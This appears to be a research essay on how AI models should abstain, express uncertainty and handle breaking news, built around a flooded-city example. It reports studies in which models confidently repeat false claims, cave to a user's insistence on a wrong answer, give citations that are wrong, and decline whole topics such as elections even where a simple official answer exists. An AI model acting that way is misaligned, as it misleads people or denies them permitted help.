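On the new questions, answers given with more than 85% confidence were right two times in three. Under the experiment's scoring rule, the selector would have done better by never answering. Part of the problem was the automatic grading, which accepted only exact matches. When a person reviewed a sample of the responses, many answers marked wrong were right. After those corrections, the selector's result on NQ-Open was too close to zero to tell whether it was positive or negative, so the corrections didn't show that the selector was worth using there.

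The selector's ranking of answers held up much better than its probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.79 on NQ-Open, so the ranking still helped identify weaker answers even when the probabilities were no longer accurate. A developer moving an assistant to a new subject could often keep the signal, but would have to reset the threshold using questions from that subject.

### How wording changes abstention

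The same model can be cautious or reckless depending on how the conversation is phrased. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four open models questions that each had previously got wrong, along with passages on the right topic that did not contain the answer. Abstaining was therefore usually the sensible choice. In some versions, the conversation included the model's earlier wrong answer, stated as a fact. In others, the user claimed to be certain of that wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

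After its own confident statement, Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often than when the conversation contained no earlier answer. Of the 383 questions on which it had originally abstained, it now gave the earlier wrong answer to 160. When the user insisted, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often. Some of that increase may come from the request itself, since a model that can't confirm a claim may say so without being less sure of its own answer. A third model, Nemotron, hardly ever abstained, whatever the wording.

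Pagadala and colleagues measured these shifts with fixed passages and no search tools, so agents that search for evidence themselves may react differently. In their other tests, which did use agents, Nemotron received the decisive passage at the start of 51 searches, but in 19 of them it kept searching until it ran out of turns and returned nothing. A user could mistake that for a decision to abstain.

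Pressure from the user also made responses worse when the passages contained the answer. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy for gpt-oss fell from 94.9% to 82.4% and abstention rose from 0.4% to 8.3%. So a frightened resident who writes "I'm sure the water is contaminated, please confirm" might get a less useful reply than a neighbour who asks neutrally, even if their assistants find the same notice.

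The effect of a developer's instruction to abstain depends on the model and the wording. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given level. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required level reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. At a required level of 100%, where almost any doubt should lead to an abstention, only 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80%. Developers who write a threshold into a prompt therefore have to measure its effect for each model and each wording.

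### Where the newest models stand

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, and the newest ones can be far better at withholding wrong answers. Artificial Analysis's factual benchmark, AA-Omniscience, reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know (arrowtsx.dev, *Bigger models are not the way*, 2026). In June 2026 the rate was 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for the open model GLM-5.2. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 4.2% by November, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

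If two models each get half of the questions right, the one with a hallucination rate of 86% answers 93 questions in 100 and gets 46% of those answers wrong, while the one with a rate of 4.2% answers 52 and gets about 4% wrong. The November figure comes from an updated version of the benchmark, so the comparison with June is approximate. The rate also does not measure how often a model withholds a right answer. But the comparison shows that language models can avoid the near-total failure to abstain that Mohamadi and colleagues found in earlier leading models.

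A model that abstains well may still be unable to put an accurate number on its confidence. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, about a test of expert knowledge, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from early 2026, with 45.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. A model would get roughly that result if it claimed to be 96% sure of every answer. Errors in the test may explain some of the gap, since one investigation suggested that about 30% of the test's own chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

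Models also answer easy questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When models had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a task, the average fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The tasks are harder for AI than they look, because the researchers built them from questions that at least one leading model had failed.

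This inconsistency is partly good news for an assistant that can abstain. The top five models solved every family of related tasks at least once in four tries, so many of their errors were lapses that repeating the question might expose. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. An assistant should therefore check its answer more carefully when a resident sends a photograph of a water notice than when they paste in the text.

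### Which thresholds can these signals support?

A developer can justify a confidence threshold only with answers to the kind of question it will be used for. If an assistant's true accuracy above the threshold is a or less, the probability that it gets n answers in a row right is at most aⁿ. To bring that probability below 5%, the developer needs 19 right answers in a row for a threshold of 85%, 49 for 94% and 299 for 99%. If the assistant makes even one error, the developer needs more answers.

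Even that tests only average accuracy. Answers just above a threshold are usually less reliable than the rest, and they are the ones the threshold matters for. Terven and colleagues' selector was right 89% of the time when it required more than 85%, so its least certain answers may well have been right less than 85% of the time.

For familiar types of factual questions, a well-calibrated filter can therefore support thresholds of 65% to 85%, although a modest model would have to withhold most of its answers. The newest models may support around 95% on such questions while still answering about half of them, if we are interpreting Gemini 4 Carbon's rate correctly. A threshold of 99%, which Mohamadi and colleagues suggest for medical diagnosis, requires hundreds of checked answers in that exact field, and a model's own confidence can't replace them.

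In the flooded city, the assistant needed to be 94% sure before calling the water safe, if a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm and the utility was answering its phone. A developer is unlikely to have 49 checked answers about tap water in a rising flood, two hours after the last notice. The assistant's confidence can still help it spot a notice it may have misread. But whether the water is safe now depends on how quickly conditions change after a notice goes out, and the assistant has to estimate that from the time on the notice and the state of the river.

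## How should uncertainty be worded?

An assistant that estimates an 80% chance that the tap water is safe still has to put that into words for the resident. Good wording would make people check doubtful answers without making them distrust sound ones. Many scientists, officials and journalists leave uncertainty out because they fear that admitting any doubt will lower trust.

### Does stating uncertainty cost trust?

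*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

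Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. Part of that loss is reasonable, since people should trust a number less when they learn it is less certain than it looked. But the caveat gave no limits on how far off the number might be, and readers thought the number much more uncertain after reading the caveat than after seeing the range.

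People also reacted more to the presence of uncertainty than to its size. Halving or doubling the range did not clearly change how uncertain they thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make the number seem uncertain.

A field test on the BBC News website gave similar results. Readers of a real article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered questions about it, the range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably change trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had volunteered and already rated the statisticians highly, so a more suspicious audience might react differently. In a survey experiment with 10,519 people, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around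 statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found that a range around COVID-19 figures may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source.

Average results can hide opposite reactions to stated uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that in earlier studies of environmental health risks, giving a range for the risk made officials seem honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of participants, but dishonest and incompetent to between 8% and 20%.

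A range suits a quantity such as unemployment, but the resident has asked a yes-or-no question. Weather forecasts are a closer comparison because they can give the chance of an event that people must prepare for. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, reported the two benefits named in the title. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes an experiment that found both benefits when 304 students did the road-salting task from the false-alarm research over 120 simulated days. Salting again cost $1,000, but an unsalted freeze cost $6,000, so salting paid off whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

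All four groups saw a forecast temperature, and three of them saw additional information. The table covers the 150 participants in the analysis who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The loss is how far, on average, their decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

| Added to the temperature | Loss per decision | Trust in the forecast (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of freezing, as a percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
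| The same chance, as days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 |
| Advice to salt or not | $293 | 2.2 |
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 |

The numbers raised trust in these forecasts. A forecast of 35°F looks wrong when the night turns out colder, but adding a 20% chance of freezing allows for that. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that people benefit from such numbers with or without higher education. The format may matter, though. The review of uncertainty research describes small focus groups on breast screening in which a graph with a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust.

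LeClerc also found that showing probabilities no longer improved decisions or trust when the less accurate forecasts came first, so good wording may not make up for an assistant's poor early answers. And when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, people who saw that figure salted less often than people who didn't, although salting was the better choice. In a flood, a resident who reads that there is a 20% chance of contamination may likewise decide that 20% is small and drink the water.

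### What readers infer from a model's answer

Language models' answers often sound certain. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models favored decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and so hedged little. It also cites an earlier study in which models required to state their confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's explanations convey its internal confidence. They showed 301 participants questions with answers and explanations from one of three older models, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an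 AUROC of 75% to 78%. The estimates of people who read the normal explanations reached only 59% to 60%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The explanations therefore did not convey most of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful. On multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

Longer explanations made readers more confident across the models, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% when given only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". For one model, GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. If the assistant adds three paragraphs about how treatment plants work, the resident may trust its answer more, although none of it bears on whether the water is safe this morning.

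Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" versions of their explanations, then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, readers estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. However, their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you have nothing better to replace it with, so hedging helps only when the user can check the answer, as the earlier calculation assumed.

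Phrases also differ in strength in ways a developer might not guess. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases. They did so 88% of the time for "I'm sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the rates are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "fairly" and "pretty" could easily be chance, but the drop to 4% is too large for that. "I'm not sure" may lead people to discard an answer that is still quite likely to be right.

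### Do hedges reduce over-reliance?

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer unaided. An AI search engine answered four correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In a second group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but…"), and in a third, half began with an impersonal one ("It's unclear, but…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so wrong answers were no more likely to have one than right answers. A fourth group answered without the AI. Everyone could follow links or search the internet.

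Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, varied where hedges appeared. Their 210 British participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI had to pick it from 24. The AI was right only about 36% of the time. Participants decided whether to accept each move, and all but one group did so without seeing the piece. Some read the AI's original message, which often just repeated the person's words. Others also read a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. For two further groups, the researchers added hedges to this description, either only when the move was wrong or whenever the AI's own stated uncertainty was high.

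| Wording | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical questions** | | |
| No hedge | 67% | 12% |
| First-person hedges | 52% | 10% |
| Impersonal hedges | 60% | 11% |
| **Puzzle moves** | | |
| Original message | 78% | 21% |
| Precise description | 57% | 21% |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 26% |
| Description, hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 50% | 40% |

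First-person hedges cut over-reliance on the medical answers by 15 percentage points without increasing under-reliance. But the AI was wrong half the time, so even people who saw these hedges did slightly worse than people who had no AI. The first-person group got 73% of answers right, compared with 74% for people without AI and 64% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, lowering the average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while the impersonal ones did not. Of the people who saw the first-person version, 21% attributed the doubt to the system's own limits, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal version. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. In the flood, the doubt comes mainly from an old notice, so mentioning the notice's age would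 be more accurate than saying only "I'm not sure", and might lose the assistant less goodwill.

With the puzzle, a precise description alone cut over-reliance by 21 points without reducing acceptance of right moves, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Well-placed hedges cut over-reliance by about another 21 points, but placing them required the researchers to know which moves were wrong, which no real assistant knows. When hedges were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, people accepted fewer right moves and almost as many wrong ones as with the description alone, though neither difference was statistically clear.

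### Why a hedge on every answer carries no information

A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong. If all 100 carry the same caveat, each still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the reader has to check them all to find the ten errors. If the assistant instead hedges on 20 answers, including eight of the wrong ones, a hedged answer has a 40% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one has a 2.5% chance. The reader can then catch eight errors by checking only those 20 answers.

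A hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by the share of wrong answers that are hedged divided by the share of right answers that are hedged. In the second case, that is 80% divided by 13%, or about six. A caveat attached to every answer multiplies the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged.

The difference looks like this for three questions, with invented chances of error.

| Question and chance of error | Same caveat every time | Caveat that varies |
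|---|---|---|
| Does boiling kill germs? (1%) | "Yes. I can make mistakes, so please check." | "Yes." |
| Is the school open? (10%) | "Yes. I can make mistakes, so please check." | "Probably. The school said so last night." |
| Is the tap water safe? (20%) | "Yes. I can make mistakes, so please check." | "It was at 7:00, but the river has risen since, so check before you drink." |

An AI can hedge only some of its answers and still tell people almost nothing about which ones are wrong. In the puzzle experiment, 69% of the moves hedged because of the AI's own uncertainty were wrong, hardly more than the 64% of all moves. Yet people accepted only 49% of the right moves that carried one of these hedges, compared with 87% when the same moves had no hedge.

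The random hedges in the medical experiment carried no information either, but they still reduced over-reliance. They seem to have worked as reminders to check: people searched the internet for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without. Such reminders are useful when the AI is wrong half the time, but less so as it improves. People who saw impersonal hedges were 15 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer if it was hedged, and 12 points less likely to accept a right one. If they reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, hedging 100 randomly chosen answers would lead them to reject about 1.5 more wrong answers and about 10.5 more right ones.

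People may also stop noticing a caveat that never changes, although neither experiment ran long enough to test this. Li and Steyvers found that, with regular feedback, users can learn to correct for an AI that overstates or understates its confidence. But however much practice they get, users can't tell which answers are more reliable from a caveat that is the same every time.

### Four ways to word the same answer

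The assistant could express its doubt about the water as a number or a verbal phrase, by giving its source and the time, or by separating what is confirmed from what isn't.

| Form | Reworded answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "There is about an 80% chance that your tap water is safe." | Tested: good for forecasts, weak for language models |
| Verbal phrase | "Your tap water is probably safe, but I'm not sure." | Tested: less over-reliance, but readers may overreact |
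| Source and time | "The utility said at 7:00 that the water was safe. I have found nothing newer." | Untested in this form |
| Split | "Confirmed: the utility called the water safe at 7:00. Unconfirmed: that it is still safe. Unknown: whether floodwater has reached a pump." | Untested in this form |

A number is the most precise way to word uncertainty and seems to reduce trust the least. Weather research supports this, but its numbers came from forecasting records. An assistant has no comparable record for tap water two hours into a flood, so "80%" would look like a measurement when it is closer to a guess. Results with language models are also less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with answers from an AI that was right half the time. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer made people less confident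 in their own answers, but did not reliably make those answers more accurate. The scores came from the model itself, and such scores are often overconfident. If the assistant has a sound figure, it should probably add advice, because people may not know that a 20% chance of contamination is enough reason not to drink the water. In LeClerc and Joslyn's false-alarm experiment, people made better decisions when they saw the probability beside the advice.

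Words such as "probably" express uncertainty without an exact figure, and first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" have the clearest evidence of reducing over-reliance on a language model's answers. But readers have to guess what probability the words mean. If an assistant says "I'm not sure, but the water is probably safe," one resident might drink it and another might ignore the answer.

Naming the source and the time lets the assistant be honest even when it cannot estimate a probability. It also gives the resident something to check, such as whether the utility has posted anything since seven. The closest evidence comes from the puzzle experiment, where the precise description helped people spot errors without making them reject right moves. But a cited source can reassure people who never open it. In the medical experiment, participants clicked on a link for about a third of the answers,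 yet said they had relied on their own reading of the sources for about two-thirds. The resident may see "the utility said" and "safe" and miss the time, so the assistant should say that the notice is two hours old and that the river has risen since.

Splitting the answer into what is confirmed and what is unconfirmed tells the resident most about where the doubt lies, but it takes longer to read and leaves them to work out what to do. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a similar format, which showed a separate uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning. People who saw these scores searched the internet and opened sources less often than people who saw none, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. When the scores were attached to single words, people agreed with the AI more. A list of confirmed and unconfirmed points might likewise make the resident think someone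 has already done the checking.

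## What should an assistant do in a crisis?

Careful wording helps only if the assistant has reliable information. In the first hours of a flood or a war, it may find an outdated notice and several rumours, but no verified reports.

### Why breaking events are hard

A language model's own knowledge stops when its developers finish collecting its training text. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, five weeks after his death. Copilot's reply also gave the date he died. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by 22 public broadcasters, reports these errors and lists outdated information among the most common problems.

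Developers let assistants search the web to fix this, but early in an event a search finds rumours before reports. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. The airline denied it, and the tracking company confirmed that none of the airline's planes had entered Iranian airspace. But the British newspaper The Telegraph and a large Australian news site had also carried the claim. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that six of 11 leading chatbots stated the claim as fact six days after it first appeared. Unlike a journalist, a chatbot can't ring the airline to check, so it depends on what others have put online.

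Some publishers deliberately fill the web with false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, also publishes Talbot and Olson's audits. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* reports that the Pravda network, a Russian propaganda operation, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. A flood in a small city gets little coverage, and an article in Lawfare warns that a handful of unreliable sources can shape an answer on such topics.

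Official facts also change. When the broadcasters asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, 47% of the answers had significant problems, not counting faulty sourcing, compared with 9% when they asked how many countries were hosting the 2026 football World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates. Such an answer can be wrong even if every detail in it was once true. In the flooded city, an assistant that combined last night's road closures with this morning's list of shelters could send a family down a road that has since flooded.

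People also want to know who is to blame and which pictures are genuine before anyone has confirmed either. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, social media users asked a chatbot to verify claims but encountered more falsehoods, according to The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025).

### What the tests found

In March 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a quotation. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers took 200 excerpts, one from each of ten articles by 20 publishers, and asked eight tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok. An ordinary Google search would have found each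 article within its first three results.

The tools got 60% of the answers wrong, according to the German broadcaster DW, with failure rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt 15 times and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of its errors came without any warning. The test covers only the narrow skill of identifying sources, but a resident who reads "the utility said at 7:00" depends on it.

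NewsGuard tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading in the news. They did so in 35% of answers in August 2025 and in more than 28% in January 2026, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). These rates don't show how often a neutral question gets a false answer, because the prompts imitate not only innocent users but also users who already believe the claim or want to produce propaganda. In June 2025, NewsGuard collected 30 answers from each of 11 systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

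The EBU's study, published in October 2025, used answers collected in May and June from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists working in 14 languages rated 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. That figure includes missing context and poor sourcing, though it is often quoted as an error rate. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, with little difference between the four assistants. Sourcing problems affected 31%, largely because Gemini had them in 72% of its answers. The assistants refused to answer 17 of the 3,113 questions in a wider set, or 0.5%.

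Two tests published within three days of each other in August 2026 have results that seem to conflict. Over five months, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put a neutral question about each claim they were checking to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models shortly before publishing the fact check. They identified 39 major errors, including Grok's misidentification of a video of a fire near a Glasgow railway station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. The results were more favourable in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), for which the American public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Overall, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. These chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often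 than a first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

The tests differed in ways that could explain most of this. Full Fact reported 39 errors but not how many answers it had collected, so its error rate can't be calculated. It also asked its questions before its own fact checks appeared, while NPR asked in mid-July about stories that had been spreading since as early as December. Full Fact asked mostly about images, whereas NPR asked about events. Of the 33 errors Full Fact lists from before publication, 27 involved pictures or video.

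Both companies that answered Full Fact objected to its method. OpenAI said that Full Fact bypassed the ordinary ChatGPT app and supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when it retested them. But Google retested after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were probably already online. Chatbots therefore seem fairly good at rejecting a written claim that someone has already debunked, and worse with new pictures, which residents of a flooding city are likely to need help with.

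Tests from later in 2026 show large differences between systems. Before the American midterm elections, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven chatbots on real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report on the results, 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* found at least one factual error in 9% of ChatGPT's answers about the news, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's.

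Small changes in a question can also matter. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six commercial chatbots on emerging news, found that they performed badly on imperfect prompts and that accuracy varied a lot by region. Someone typing on a phone during a flood is unlikely to write a perfect prompt. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put the same 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old rules as current or gave a single rule where the UK's four nations have different ones. None of these tests used official notices about water or shelters, so applying their results to the flood takes some guesswork.

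### Did answering more questions make the answers worse?

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) argues that chatbots gave up accuracy to answer more prompts. They declined 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, while the share they answered falsely rose from 18% to 35%. The table adds two audits from earlier in the summer of 2025, one of them from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column shows selective risk, the error rate among the prompts that chatbots answered.

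| Audit | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Debunked the claim | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between the two Augusts, chatbots gave 14 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 prompts. If declining to answer does neither good nor harm, the change was an improvement only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a right one. Few people would weigh wrong answers that lightly for news about a war.

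But the audits in between don't fit a simple trade-off. From June to July 2025, chatbots declined less often and repeated fewer falsehoods. From July to August, the share of false answers rose by 15 points while non-responses fell by only five. Even if every newly answered prompt had received a false answer, that would explain only a third of the rise. NewsGuard changes the claims from one audit to the next and used only ten of them in January 2026. If it used about as many in 2025, two or three unusually persuasive falsehoods could change the total substantially. The change also varied by system. Mistral's chatbot repeated 37% of the false claims in both years (Euronews, 2025).

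In the BBC's tests, by contrast, accuracy improved as refusals fell. The BBC rated the same four assistants in December 2024 and again in mid-2025. Refusals fell from 13 to one, and the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini had made 12 of the 13 refusals, yet it improved the most, from 46% to 25%. But the assistants had refused only about 3% of questions in the first round, too few for the extra answers to change the average much.

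Web search probably changed both how often chatbots answer and how accurate their answers are. Without search, a chatbot has to decline or guess at many questions about this week's events. With search, it can answer them, but the information it finds may be false. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers were also updating their chatbots to respond to more prompts. Both changes made chatbots more useful for some questions and more likely to spread falsehoods on others. To separate the effects of the two changes, researchers would have to test one model on the same claims with search on and off, and with and without permission to abstain.

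Better sources might improve accuracy without reducing coverage. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes research in which models judged claims using summaries from a fact-checking site. The best setup scored 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. No such summaries exist for a flood that has just begun, so the result shows how much an assistant gains once somebody has checked the claims.

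### Decline, use official sources or hedge?

One policy is to decline questions about a sensitive event and send people elsewhere. Google's Gemini often did this before the British general election of July 2024, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard has described such refusals as an early "do no harm" strategy. The policy is easy to apply and protects people from errors that nobody has thought to test for.

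A ban on a whole topic blocks "When do the polls close?" along with "Who should I vote for?", although the first has a simple official answer. An assistant that evades some questions can also still get others wrong. The Reuters Institute cites an investigation of Copilot during Swiss and German elections in 2023 that found both errors and "evasive answers". Refusing to answer can also help those who want a subject avoided. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive.

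How much people lose when an assistant turns them away depends on where they go next. The British government's AI Security Institute found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used an internet search. A voter sent to a search engine weeks before an election might therefore lose little more than time, but a resident whose street is flooding has less time to look elsewhere.

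Another policy is to answer only from official sources. The ODI, a British open data institute, tested models on questions about public services and concluded that models need to put authoritative government information first. An approved list is also harder to evade than a list of banned sites. The Decoder reports that after Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network directly in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on a Russian social media platform.

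But official sources can be slow, and in a war they may belong to one of the sides. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP she was concerned about Grok "receiving instructions to provide pre-authorised answers" on sensitive matters (Dawn, 2025). She was criticising instructions from Grok's developers, but requiring assistants to rely only on official sources in wartime would let a government authorise the answers. Assistants can also misread good sources. Claude's sources had the highest average quality in Forum AI's test, yet four in ten of its answers contained an error.

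The third policy is to answer and say how well each part is supported. Many of the broadcasters' journalists wanted something like this. One BBC reviewer complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when it should have said "we don't know". Anthropic told NPR that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict.

Hedges fail when readers reach them too late. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph, under a heading about caveats, did it say that it had found no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but doubted that it does much good after a long run of false statements.

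Companies also mix these policies in response to reported errors. When NPR told Microsoft which questions its search summaries had got wrong, summaries stopped appearing for those questions. In their replies to NPR, none of the companies set out a rule for emergencies. A single rule would be hard to write, because questions in the same emergency have very different stakes.

### Four questions from the flooded city

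At nine o'clock the river is still rising, and the latest notice from the water utility is two hours old. The table shows how each kind of failure could harm the resident or someone else.

| Question | Miss | False alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the water safe? | The resident drinks contaminated water. | The resident boils clean water or uses up bottled water. | The resident guesses or asks a neighbour. |
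| Where is the shelter? | A family crosses floodwater to a shelter that has closed. | A family avoids an open shelter and stays at home. | A family loses time, and perhaps the last dry road. |
| Who caused it? | People believe for a while that a guilty party is innocent. | An innocent person faces threats. | People wait for an investigation. |
| Is this photo real? | People dismiss a true picture of a broken levee and stay. | People flee, or pass on a fake. | People judge the picture by eye. |

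Suppose the assistant estimates an 80% chance that the water is safe. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it needs to be more than 90% sure before calling the water safe, whether or not the utility can be reached. But a 20% chance of contamination is far too low to announce that the water is contaminated. The assistant can avoid both claims by telling people what to do: "Don't drink the tap water yet. The utility called it safe at 7:00, but the river has risen since and I have found nothing newer. Use bottled water if you have it. If you don't, boil the water, which kills germs but doesn't remove chemicals. The utility's emergency line will have the latest."

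This reply puts the action first because a frightened reader may read no further. A resident without bottled water can also follow it, whereas a bare "I don't know" would leave them with nothing to act on. Once the utility publishes a new notice, the assistant should drop the hedge and report what the notice says and when it was issued. If the notice says not to use the water at all, the assistant must also drop the advice to boil it.

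The question about the shelter is different because silence may be as dangerous as a wrong answer, and a phone call can often settle the matter. Suppose the city listed a school as open at eight, and the assistant estimates a 70% chance that it is still open. Suppose also that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −3 and silence −1, with 0.2 subtracted for making the call. A plain answer then scores −0.2 on average. An answer that the family checks before leaving scores 0.2, if a wrong answer caught by the call counts the same as silence. The assistant should therefore name the school at once: "The city listed Hill Road School as open at 8:00. Call this number before you leave, and don't drive through floodwater."

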